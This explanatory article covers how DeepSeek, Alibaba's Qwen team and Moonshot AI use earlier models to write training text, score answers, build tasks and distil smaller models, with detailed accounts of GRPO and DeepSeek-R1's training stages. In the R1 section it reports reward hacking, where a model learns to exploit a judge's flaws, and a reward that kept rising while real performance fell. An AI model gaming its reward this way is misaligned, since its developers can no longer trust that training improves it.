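# How DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot use their own models to train the next ones, and whether Western regulators can reach it

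## The three developers and how a language model is trained

DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI are Chinese developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They let anyone download most of their models and publish long accounts of how they trained many of them. According to these accounts, the developers often use models they already have to make the next ones. An earlier model may write text for the new model's training, work out solutions for it to imitate, grade its answers or build its practice tasks. In 2026 Alibaba went further and had a model run training experiments.

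### The developers

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*. The company took its first outside investment only in June 2026, and a second round followed within months. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the second round's investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle. They include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and the carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. The round valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion. Liang still has control because he owns 99 percent of the general partner, the firm that makes the vehicle's decisions, according to registration records cited by 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The same article cites reports that state capital supplied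 27 percent of the money.

DeepSeek released its V4 series, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, in April 2026. V4.1-Flash followed in September under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026). The new model did well enough for DeepSeek to begin phasing out V4-Pro. Since 14 September, its online service has sent requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, pending the release of V4.1-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). The latest release DeepSeek lists is V4.1-Flash-1017, an update from 17 October (DeepSeek, 2026).

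Qwen is a team inside Alibaba Group, the publicly traded e-commerce and cloud-computing company. It releases models in many sizes, and until recently it gave away the small ones and sold access to the largest, the Max line. On 12 August 2026, it put the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on the download sites Hugging Face and ModelScope. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the limits on this release. The downloadable version handles only text, without the paid service's image input or full one-million-token context. Its licence resembles the MIT licence but requires attribution from anyone with more than 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A company that earns over $50 million a year from a hosting service or coding assistant built on the model must negotiate separate terms. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B is available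 in full under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

Alibaba launched its next-generation model, Qwen4-Max, as an online service on 16 November 2026 and promised to open the small and mid-size Qwen4 models later, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. For now, the largest Qwen model that outsiders can download is one generation behind the one Alibaba sells.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It is still privately held. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and a planned Hong Kong listing in early 2027. The company introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the update as K3 with much more post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. The company published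 the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence instead of a standard one.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | September 2026 |
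| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | August 2026 |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | not stated at launch | not public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | November 2026 |

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A token is a word or a piece of one. The table lists both total and active parameters because these models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. In Kimi K3, each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The total number of parameters determines how much storage a model needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires.

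### Open weights, open source and technical reports

Software is open source when anyone may read, change and redistribute the code it is built from. For a language model, the closest equivalent to that code is the training data and the programs that turned the data into weights, and an open-weight release usually contains neither. Someone who downloads Qwen3.8-27B can run it, examine its weights and train it further (Qwen recommends several tools for doing so), but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what data it was trained on. The companies use the term "open source" loosely, and DeepSeek, for example, put the download links for V4.1-Flash-1017 under the heading "Open-source release".

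Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download but too large to run on a single machine with consumer graphics cards. 问舟 (2026) calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and still about 1.4 terabytes after compression to 4 bits. In practice, cloud companies and large institutions run models of this size, and most other people rent access from them. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B fits on a good laptop.

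Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot change or withdraw them as it could an online service, because copies sit on machines it does not control. China Daily reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training to avoid releasing new attack capabilities with the weights.

A technical report is a developer's account of how it built a model. It looks like a scientific paper, but the developer decides what goes in. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a typical case, has more than fifty pages and covers the model's architecture, the software and machinery for training it, the base training, the post-training, test results and limitations. The account of how DeepSeek built its pre-training data fits on one page, while the post-training methods and the systems behind them take up about eight. Reports do not always come out with the model. Alibaba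 had published none for Qwen3.8-Max when it released the weights, and Moonshot's launch post for K3 left most training details to a forthcoming report. What developers leave out limits every conclusion an outsider can draw from these documents.

### One model, from random numbers to assistant

When a developer with one finished model starts work on another, the new model begins as a large set of random numbers, called weights. The developer feeds it text, token by token, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then penalises the model according to the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 1.6 if p was 0.2 and about 0.1 if p was 0.9. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure shifts all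 the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

In this stage the model only learns to predict text, but it does so on an enormous scale. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. It trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, including images, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). To predict that much text well, a model has to pick up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. The resulting base model contains most of what the finished assistant will know, but it is awkward to use because it only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

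Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a format. The developer collects examples, each made of a request and a good answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Training uses the same penalty as before, −ln p, but far less data. The weakness of SFT is that the model learns to imitate the examples even when they don't show the best way to solve the problem.

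In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose the new model tries a mathematics problem with a known answer eight times. Each complete attempt, from the first token to the final answer, is called a rollout. Two rollouts reach the right answer and score 1, and the other six score 0. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the two above-average rollouts more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model comes to favour approaches that work, including some that no example showed it.

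RL requires many tasks because the model learns only from those it solves some of the time. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. As the model improves, tasks that were once useful become too easy and new ones are needed. Tasks have also grown longer. In a coding exercise, a rollout may involve opening and editing files, running tests and reading error messages inside a sandbox (an isolated temporary computer), with a score only at the end.

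Developers vary this sequence. Before V4, DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning (RL) without first using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For V4, it used SFT and RL to train separate copies of the base model for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, then trained a single model to combine their skills. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek kept V4's post-training methods and says that all the substantive changes were in the data, with largely automated pipelines supplying more data, more tasks and more rollouts. If so, a good part of the progress between the two generations depended on who or what supplied the data.

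### Where an earlier model can take a person's place

People originally wrote nearly all the training material, both the web pages and books for base training and the example answers for fine-tuning. An older model can supply some of each. It can write new text for base training, for instance by turning a dense encyclopedia entry into a plain explanation with exercises. The developer can also ask it for many solutions to the same problem, keep those that reach the known answer, and use them as examples for the new model. Such material is usually called synthetic data, though it need not be wholly artificial. The model often starts from something a person wrote, and the developer may choose what to keep using a check that doesn't rely on the model's opinion.

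Reinforcement learning needs scores and tasks. A simple program can score a sum or run a software test, but it cannot assess the quality of a legal memo, so the developer needs a human or a model to judge it. Alibaba's reward system for Qwen3.8-Max ran code, compared texts and images with written criteria, and sent software agents to inspect the results. Tasks take people a long time to build, because a realistic one may require a working program with a fault in it, a set of documents or a simulated customer. A model can build these in bulk. DeepSeek's automated pipelines for V4.1-Flash produced both data and practice environments.

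An earlier model can therefore replace people in four jobs: writing text, solving problems, scoring answers and building tasks. It may be from a previous generation, a checkpoint from earlier in the same training run, or even the model being trained, and DeepSeek credits its October update to "reinforcement learning with self-feedback". Training on the outputs of a competitor's model transfers that model's abilities to the developer, but in self-training the developer relies on its own models, so the improvement has to come from somewhere else.

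In all four jobs, people still decide what to train on and what to try next. A fifth job, running the experiments, includes some of those decisions. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which researchers notice a weakness in test results or user feedback, prepare data to correct it, train once, release the model and start again. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 useful rounds of this work without human participation. Moonshot's example is more modest. An early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation (tuning the low-level programs that run on the chips) in the last stage of K3's own development.

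### Two separate questions

Whether this amounts to AI improving AI depends on what the phrase means. In a weak sense, it covers any training run that uses a model's output, including one in which the model merely rephrases what people wrote. In the strong sense, recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the making of AI systems, and each improved system does this better than the last. To place the Chinese developers' practice between the two, one has to find out how much of each gain came from the older model and how much from human choices, outside data or extra computing power. It also matters whether a better model produces a better successor or only the same material faster and more cheaply.

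Whether a Western regulator can reach the practice depends on what the regulator is trying to do. A government might want to stop a training run, see its records, or keep the finished model off its own market. It might also target something the developer needs from abroad. The three companies are Chinese, but their models' weights are on download sites used worldwide, and Alibaba and Moonshot both sell to customers outside China.

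Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A laboratory that trains its models entirely on human work could still be out of any foreign government's reach, and one that automates most of its research could still depend on suppliers and customers that a foreign government can regulate.

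## Reasoning data: from R1-Zero to R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes their training. People wrote very little of the reasoning that the models learned from. DeepSeek gave a model questions with known answers, had it attempt each question many times and rewarded the attempts that reached the correct answer. It then trained other models, including R1, on a selection of one model's solutions.

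Other researchers had already fine-tuned models on the models' own correct solutions, and DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning (RL) method, GRPO, in 2024. The new step was to start RL directly from a very large base model, without example solutions, and it caught on quickly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 may have influenced almost all the RL work on language models in 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek still used GRPO in 2026 to train the specialist models behind V4.

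A revised, peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature that September. Scientific American reports that the referees' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and give more detail about its training data. The long supplement explains who or what edited the training examples, which the January paper covers in a few lines.

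### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a score that comes from a fixed check. For a mathematics question, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For a programming problem, a program runs the model's code on test cases. The science questions are multiple choice, so the check is also a match. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

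These checks cover only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number by chance earns the same 1 as a sound one, and on a question with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. DeepSeek could have trained a second neural network to judge the reasoning, and it experimented with networks that score each step. But it found that in long training runs a model may learn to exploit the judge's flaws instead of solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. The judge would then need retraining, which takes more computing power. DeepSeek therefore used only fixed rules for R1-Zero.

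R1-Zero also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The instructions at the top of each question asked for reasoning followed by an answer. They didn't tell the model how to reason, for example by checking its work, because DeepSeek wanted to see what it would develop by itself.

### From scores to training: GRPO

GRPO compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage, A:

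A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the earlier case, two of eight answers are right and the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

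Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven are right, each of them gets only +0.38, and the single wrong answer gets −2.65. A lucky correct answer to a hard question and a mistake on an easy one therefore both affect the model strongly.

The advantages then determine how the weights change. Let ρ be the probability that the current model assigns to an answer, divided by the probability the model assigned to it at the time of writing it. For each answer, training tries to raise the value of

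min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

averaged over the group. The core of this is ρA. When A is positive, the value rises as the answer becomes more probable, and when A is negative, it rises as the answer becomes less probable.

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that a single batch of answers cannot move the model too far. If ε = 0.2, for example, the first part of the expression for a right answer with A = +1.73 grows until the answer is 1.2 times as probable as it was at first. It then stays at 2.08, so making the answer more probable gains nothing further. For a wrong answer, it stops growing once the answer's probability has fallen to 0.8 times the original.

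ρ moves away from 1 because DeepSeek uses each batch of answers for several updates. It lists the settings for one of its smaller runs, in which the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, 16 for each of 512 questions. DeepSeek split them at random into 16 portions and updated the weights after each portion. By the last portion the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote the answers.

The term βD keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. If x is the reference copy's probability for an answer divided by the current model's, then D = x − ln x − 1. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when they differ. In the same run β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The model could therefore gradually drift a long way from its starting point over thousands of steps.

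Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, needs a second network about as large as the model to predict from a partial answer how good the finished one will be. This is hard to predict when the model may change its approach partway through. DeepSeek compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is that it saves memory, computation and tuning.

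### R1-Zero: training without example solutions

DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It measured progress mainly on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American contest for strong high-school students. The model answered 15.6 percent of them correctly at the start of training. The January paper gives a final score of 71.0 percent, while the Nature version and the journal's press release on Nature Asia give 77.9 percent, a difference of about two questions. DeepSeek raised the January score to 86.7 percent by taking the most common of 64 answers to each question.

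The improvement was largest on hard problems. On MATH, a separate test with five levels of difficulty, the model soon solved 90 to 95 percent of problems at the three easiest levels. At the hardest level, its score rose from about 55 percent to 90 percent during training.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. Three experts listed words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and these words became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more common after step 8,000. The January paper calls this "self-evolution" and prints an example, labelled an "aha moment", in which the model interrupts its own algebra to start again.

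Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, thinks such language is misleading. He argues in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that training rewards every token of a correct answer, including those in detours and dead ends, so it cannot teach the model which steps were useful. The formula supports his argument, since A is a single number for the whole answer. Over many questions, training can still make a useless step less likely if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, but this is a much weaker signal than correcting the step itself. Kambhampati accepts that the extra text may help the model reach the answer, but doubts that it shows a reader how the model got there.

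He also stresses how much R1-Zero depended on its base model. A model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, so the base model must already produce the right answer some of the time. RL can then make that answer the usual one, though researchers still argue over whether it can do more. DeepSeek's early failures fit this account. When it tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, their AIME scores barely moved, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It succeeded only after moving to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

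The base model's training data seems to matter as well as its size. DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, which then scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024. The version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9 percent. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. It could therefore already write plausible solutions, and RL could pick out the good ones.

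R1-Zero was good at mathematics but a poor assistant. Its output was hard to read, mixed Chinese and English within a single piece of reasoning, and gave little more than a final answer after the reasoning. It scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant that DeepSeek had built from the same base model, scored 86.1.

### R1, stage by stage

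To get a model that was both capable and pleasant to use, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero to generate examples. It gathered several thousand varied questions and had R1-Zero write multiple solutions to each. Programs then removed solutions with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 edited the rest, translating the reasoning into the language of the question, tidying the format and writing a readable solution to go with the final answer.

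Human annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then gave these before-and-after pairs to a language model as examples for rewriting more, and annotators checked the results. R1's use of "I" in its reasoning comes from this stage. DeepSeek chose the first person because users find it more engaging, and admits that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should. In the supplement, DeepSeek attributes R1's lively manner mainly to its engineers' choices and warns against reading it as a sign of humanlike intelligence.

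DeepSeek used an even older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to help check programming answers. It had collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two contest sites that do not publish their test cases, and had V2.5 write programs that generate test inputs for each problem. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and from the rest chose tests that known faulty solutions failed.

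DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this starting set, which it calls cold-start data, and then ran RL much as it had for R1-Zero. It added one reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward kept the model from mixing languages and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek used it anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read.

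Next, DeepSeek used the improved model to generate training data by rejection sampling, which keeps only a model's correct solutions as training examples. The resulting text can be used to train any model. RL also uses wrong answers, by making them less likely, but it changes only the model that wrote them.

A simple program could not reliably match the answers to some of the new questions, so DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the model's answer agreed with the reference answer. DeepSeek then filtered out solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained overlong paragraphs or blocks of code. About 627,000 reasoning examples remained, mostly in mathematics (395,285) and programming (211,129). DeepSeek added 177,812 general examples on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. It took many of these from V3's fine-tuning data and had V3 write out reasoning for some of them,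 which annotators checked.

The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, or roughly 0.03 percent of the 14.8 trillion used in V3-Base's original training. DeepSeek reports that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $10,000 at its assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is little more than a cent per example, excluding the annotators' work.

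DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the 804,745 examples. It did not reuse the weights from the previous RL run, so R1 could learn what that run had taught the earlier model only from the text that model had written. DeepSeek finished with a second round of RL, which used the same fixed checks for reasoning questions and two reward models for general ones. It trained the reward models on ranked answers to judge whether a reply is helpful and whether it is harmless.

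The table follows this sequence. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate models. The last column gives the share of hard problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, that each model solved.

| Model | Starting weights | What it learned from | Hard coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Its own attempts, scored by fixed rules | 17.1% |
| R1-Dev1 | V3-Base | Several thousand starting examples, mainly R1-Zero solutions edited by V3 and annotators | 23.2% |
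| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1 | Its own attempts, scored by fixed rules | 30.4% |
| R1-Dev3 | V3-Base | About 627,000 solutions from Dev2, and 178,000 general examples drawn largely from V3's data | 33.2% |
| R1 | R1-Dev3 | Its own attempts, scored by fixed rules and reward models | 34.4% |

Dev1 did better on these problems than R1-Zero, the model that had written most of its examples. Both started from V3-Base, so the difference must come from the steps in between, when programs selected the solutions and V3 and the annotators edited them. The scores do not separate the effects of these steps. The RL run that produced Dev2 brought the largest gain, about 7 points, and the next two steps added about 3 points and 1 point. DeepSeek intended the last round of RL mainly to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

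R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, against 39.2 percent for V3. It also solved 75 percent of AIME 2025, a contest held after its training, so the earlier result probably did not come only from memorised questions. R1 was also a much better assistant than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares answers to everyday requests, R1 won 87.6 percent of its comparisons and R1-Zero won 24.7 percent. R1-Zero still did better on some hard tests. It scored 88.1 percent against R1's 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and 75.8 percent against 71.5 on graduate-level science questions.

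DeepSeek estimates that all of this cost $294,000, including the creation of the data. R1-Zero trained on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 trained on the same chips for about 80. Scientific American notes that the base model had already cost about $6 million, so the reasoning training added only about 5 percent to the cost.

DeepSeek also tried a tighter loop, modelled on the Go program AlphaGo. The model broke an answer into steps and searched among possible continuations, while a second network estimated which ones looked promising. The answers the search found then trained both networks, and the cycle repeated. The method did not work well. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and when DeepSeek limited the number, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train. DeepSeek cautions that its failure does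 not rule the approach out, but R1 came from a few separate stages planned by people rather than a self-running cycle.

### Small models trained on the same data

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the same 800,000 or so examples it used to train R1. This is distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The January paper describes the examples as R1's, but by its own account most of the reasoning came from Dev2, the model that preceded R1's final two stages.

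The small models did well even though they received no RL. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model that did not reason at length. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.7 percent, almost the same as a Llama model five times its size, so the choice of base model mattered here as well.

DeepSeek compared RL with imitation by training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one with RL, as it had R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps, and that copy scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. The other, which it only fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 percent. For a model of this size, imitating a stronger model worked much better than trial and error and needed far less computing power. A developer that owns one strong reasoning model can therefore produce many smaller ones at little cost.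 But it needs the strong model first, and DeepSeek concludes that further progress may require better base models and larger RL runs.

### Moonshot's Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI arrived at a similar method at the same time. *Kimi k1.5*, a technical report from January 2025, describes a model that scored 77.5 percent on AIME 2024. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot gave most of its rewards for correct final answers, compared each answer with the average of its group, and used neither tree search nor a second network to predict rewards. It had no counterpart to R1-Zero, because it first trained its model on a small set of checked reasoning examples before RL.

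Moonshot also used a model to choose the questions. An earlier version of its model tried each question ten times, and Moonshot used the share of correct answers to measure difficulty. It dropped questions whose answers the model could guess without reasoning, so fewer lucky guesses were rewarded. It also rewarded shorter correct answers more than longer ones, whereas DeepSeek let R1-Zero's answers grow longer.

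### What people supplied

R1-Zero learned without example solutions, but it still depended on human work. Its base model was trained on web pages and e-books, most of them written by people, although the crawl also picked up many answers by OpenAI's models. The questions for RL on reasoning included 26,000 in mathematics from exams and competitions, 22,000 in science, 17,000 from programming contests and 8,000 software faults from the code-sharing site GitHub. Another 15,000 were logic problems, some from the web and some generated by programs. Every question came with a way to check the answer, such as a reference answer, a correct option or a set of tests. When V2.5 wrote the tests, DeepSeek validated them against solutions it already knew were correct.

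People also wrote the rules that compare answers, reward the right format and measure how much of the text is in the intended language. They excluded proofs, set the order of the stages and chose what the filters should remove. For R1, annotators set the style of the reasoning, checked the rewritten examples and verified the reasoning that V3 had added to general questions.

The models wrote nearly all the text between the question and the final answer. That was the most laborious part to write by hand, and DeepSeek argues that human solutions would have worked less well because people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that a model can learn from. R1-Zero improved because an external check, usually against an answer that a person had worked out earlier, separated its good attempts from the bad. The model's own assessment of a solution did not count in its training.

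The method worked less well for tasks without such an answer. DeepSeek found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a reference, but was less reliable on long or open-ended writing. For general requests, DeepSeek instead used V3's existing examples and the two reward models. When it trained a model against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

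## Earlier models as writers of training text and as teachers

R1's fine-tuning data came to about 4 billion tokens, while a base model trains on trillions. Alibaba's previous generation of models supplied trillions of tokens of base-training text for Qwen3, the family it released in spring 2025. The larger Qwen3 models then taught the smaller ones.

### Qwen3's base-training text

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, twice as many tokens as it used for Qwen2.5, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Some of the new text came from PDF files and similar documents. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, to transcribe them, then used the text model Qwen2.5 to clean up the transcriptions. This produced trillions of tokens. People presumably wrote most of these documents, so the models mainly made existing text usable.

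Alibaba also used Qwen2.5 and two specialised versions, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, to write new textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code in dozens of fields. Alibaba puts this at "trillions" of tokens too, which could mean anything from about a twentieth of the total to a third or more.

Alibaba first trained the models on over 30 trillion tokens of general material, then on about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. It also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, and used the labels to choose the mixture. No team of people could label that much text, so software must have done most of the labelling as well.

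The resulting base models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models roughly twice their size. Qwen3-14B matched Qwen2.5-32B, for example, and Qwen3-32B matched Qwen2.5-72B. But Alibaba had also doubled the amount of data and changed the architecture and training schedule, so these scores don't show how much the synthetic text contributed.

### Kimi K2's rephrasing

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a more direct test, which Moonshot ran for K2, its trillion-parameter model from July 2025. The company was worried about running short of good human text. Training on an encyclopedia article once doesn't teach a model all the facts in it, but repeating the article helps less each time and can lead the model to memorise the wording. Moonshot therefore had a language model rewrite such texts, so that K2 could train on the same facts in different words.

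Moonshot prompted the model to write faithful versions in various styles and from various points of view. Because language models tend to cut long texts short, Moonshot split each long document into pieces, had the model rewrite them in order with the surrounding context available, and joined the results. Finally, it compared the meaning of each new passage with that of its source.

Moonshot tried rewriting Wikipedia text with an early checkpoint of K2, then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. After ten passes over the original text, the model answered 23.76 percent correctly. Ten passes over text rewritten once gave 27.39 percent, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.94 percent. Most of the 5-point improvement came with a single rewrite, so variety can explain only part of it. The rewritten text may also have been easier to learn from.

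This test measured recall, and rewriting an article can add a missing true fact only by drawing on what the rewriting model already knows. Moonshot was also more cautious in the full training run, rewriting each collection of texts at most twice. For mathematics, it turned good documents into something like study notes and translated material from other languages into English.

Moonshot describes the model that rewrote the text only as "a large language model", so it may not have been one of the company's own. Moonshot also regards synthetic data as an unsettled way to keep improving models. It lists difficulties including keeping facts accurate across many subjects, avoiding invented or toxic content, and making the method work on very large datasets.

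### Later models

Moonshot has since put more emphasis on other changes. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) highlights training on text and images together from an early stage. For K3, Moonshot reports about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency, a measure of how well a model turns computing power into performance. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes this gain to several architecture changes and "refined training and data recipes", so how much of it came from better text is unknown. Alibaba's methods are even harder to trace because it released Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report.

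DeepSeek has been removing model-written text from its base-training data. For V4, it filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates. For V4.1-Flash, it also removed poor machine translations and the output of less capable models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls such text "implicit duplication" because it mostly restates existing information, and says it may do harm over a long training run.

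K2's rephrased articles also restate existing information. But Moonshot chose good sources, checked the results and limited the number of versions, whereas DeepSeek was filtering text that other people had put on the web for their own purposes, so the two policies are compatible. DeepSeek avoided large-scale synthesis for V4.1-Flash's image data, arguing that raw web data was rich enough, but it is testing ways for models to help improve its text data, in preparation for "future large-scale synthetic data".

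### Model collapse

The standard objection to training on model-written text comes from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. The text got steadily worse. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

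Part of the problem is that rare things drop out of a sample. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a perfect model writes a thousand new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on those texts cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Each generation loses a little more and adds mistakes of its own.

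The damage depends heavily on whether the new text replaces the old. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, quality fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided collapse when synthetic data was added to the real data from earlier rounds instead of replacing it. Rare facts can then still reach the next model. Filtering can remove mistakes before a model learns them, but it can't restore what is missing.

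Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all meet the main condition of keeping a large stock of human text. Alibaba added its synthetic text to web pages, books and transcribed documents, though it does not disclose the proportions. Moonshot also tied each rewritten passage to a source and compared the two. Mistakes cannot build up from one version to the next if each rewrite starts from the original. DeepSeek relies mostly on filtering. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another approach, used outside these companies for a separate family of open models. The developers base their synthetic data for later training on real material and aim for variety, but many of their pipelines do no checking.

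DeepSeek's scores show no sign of collapse so far. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash's base model answered 30.1 percent of questions correctly on a test of obscure facts, compared with 28.3 percent for the base model of its predecessor, V3.2. V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters as V3.2. The much larger V4-Pro reached 55.2 percent.

### Small Qwen models taught by large ones

After finishing the Qwen3 base models, Alibaba put the two largest, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, to learn from those two, a method it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

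The small model, or student, first imitates answers that the large one, the teacher, has already written. DeepSeek trained small models this way on R1's 800,000 examples. The student sees only the teacher's text during this training, so when it writes by itself and makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, it has had no practice at continuing from them.

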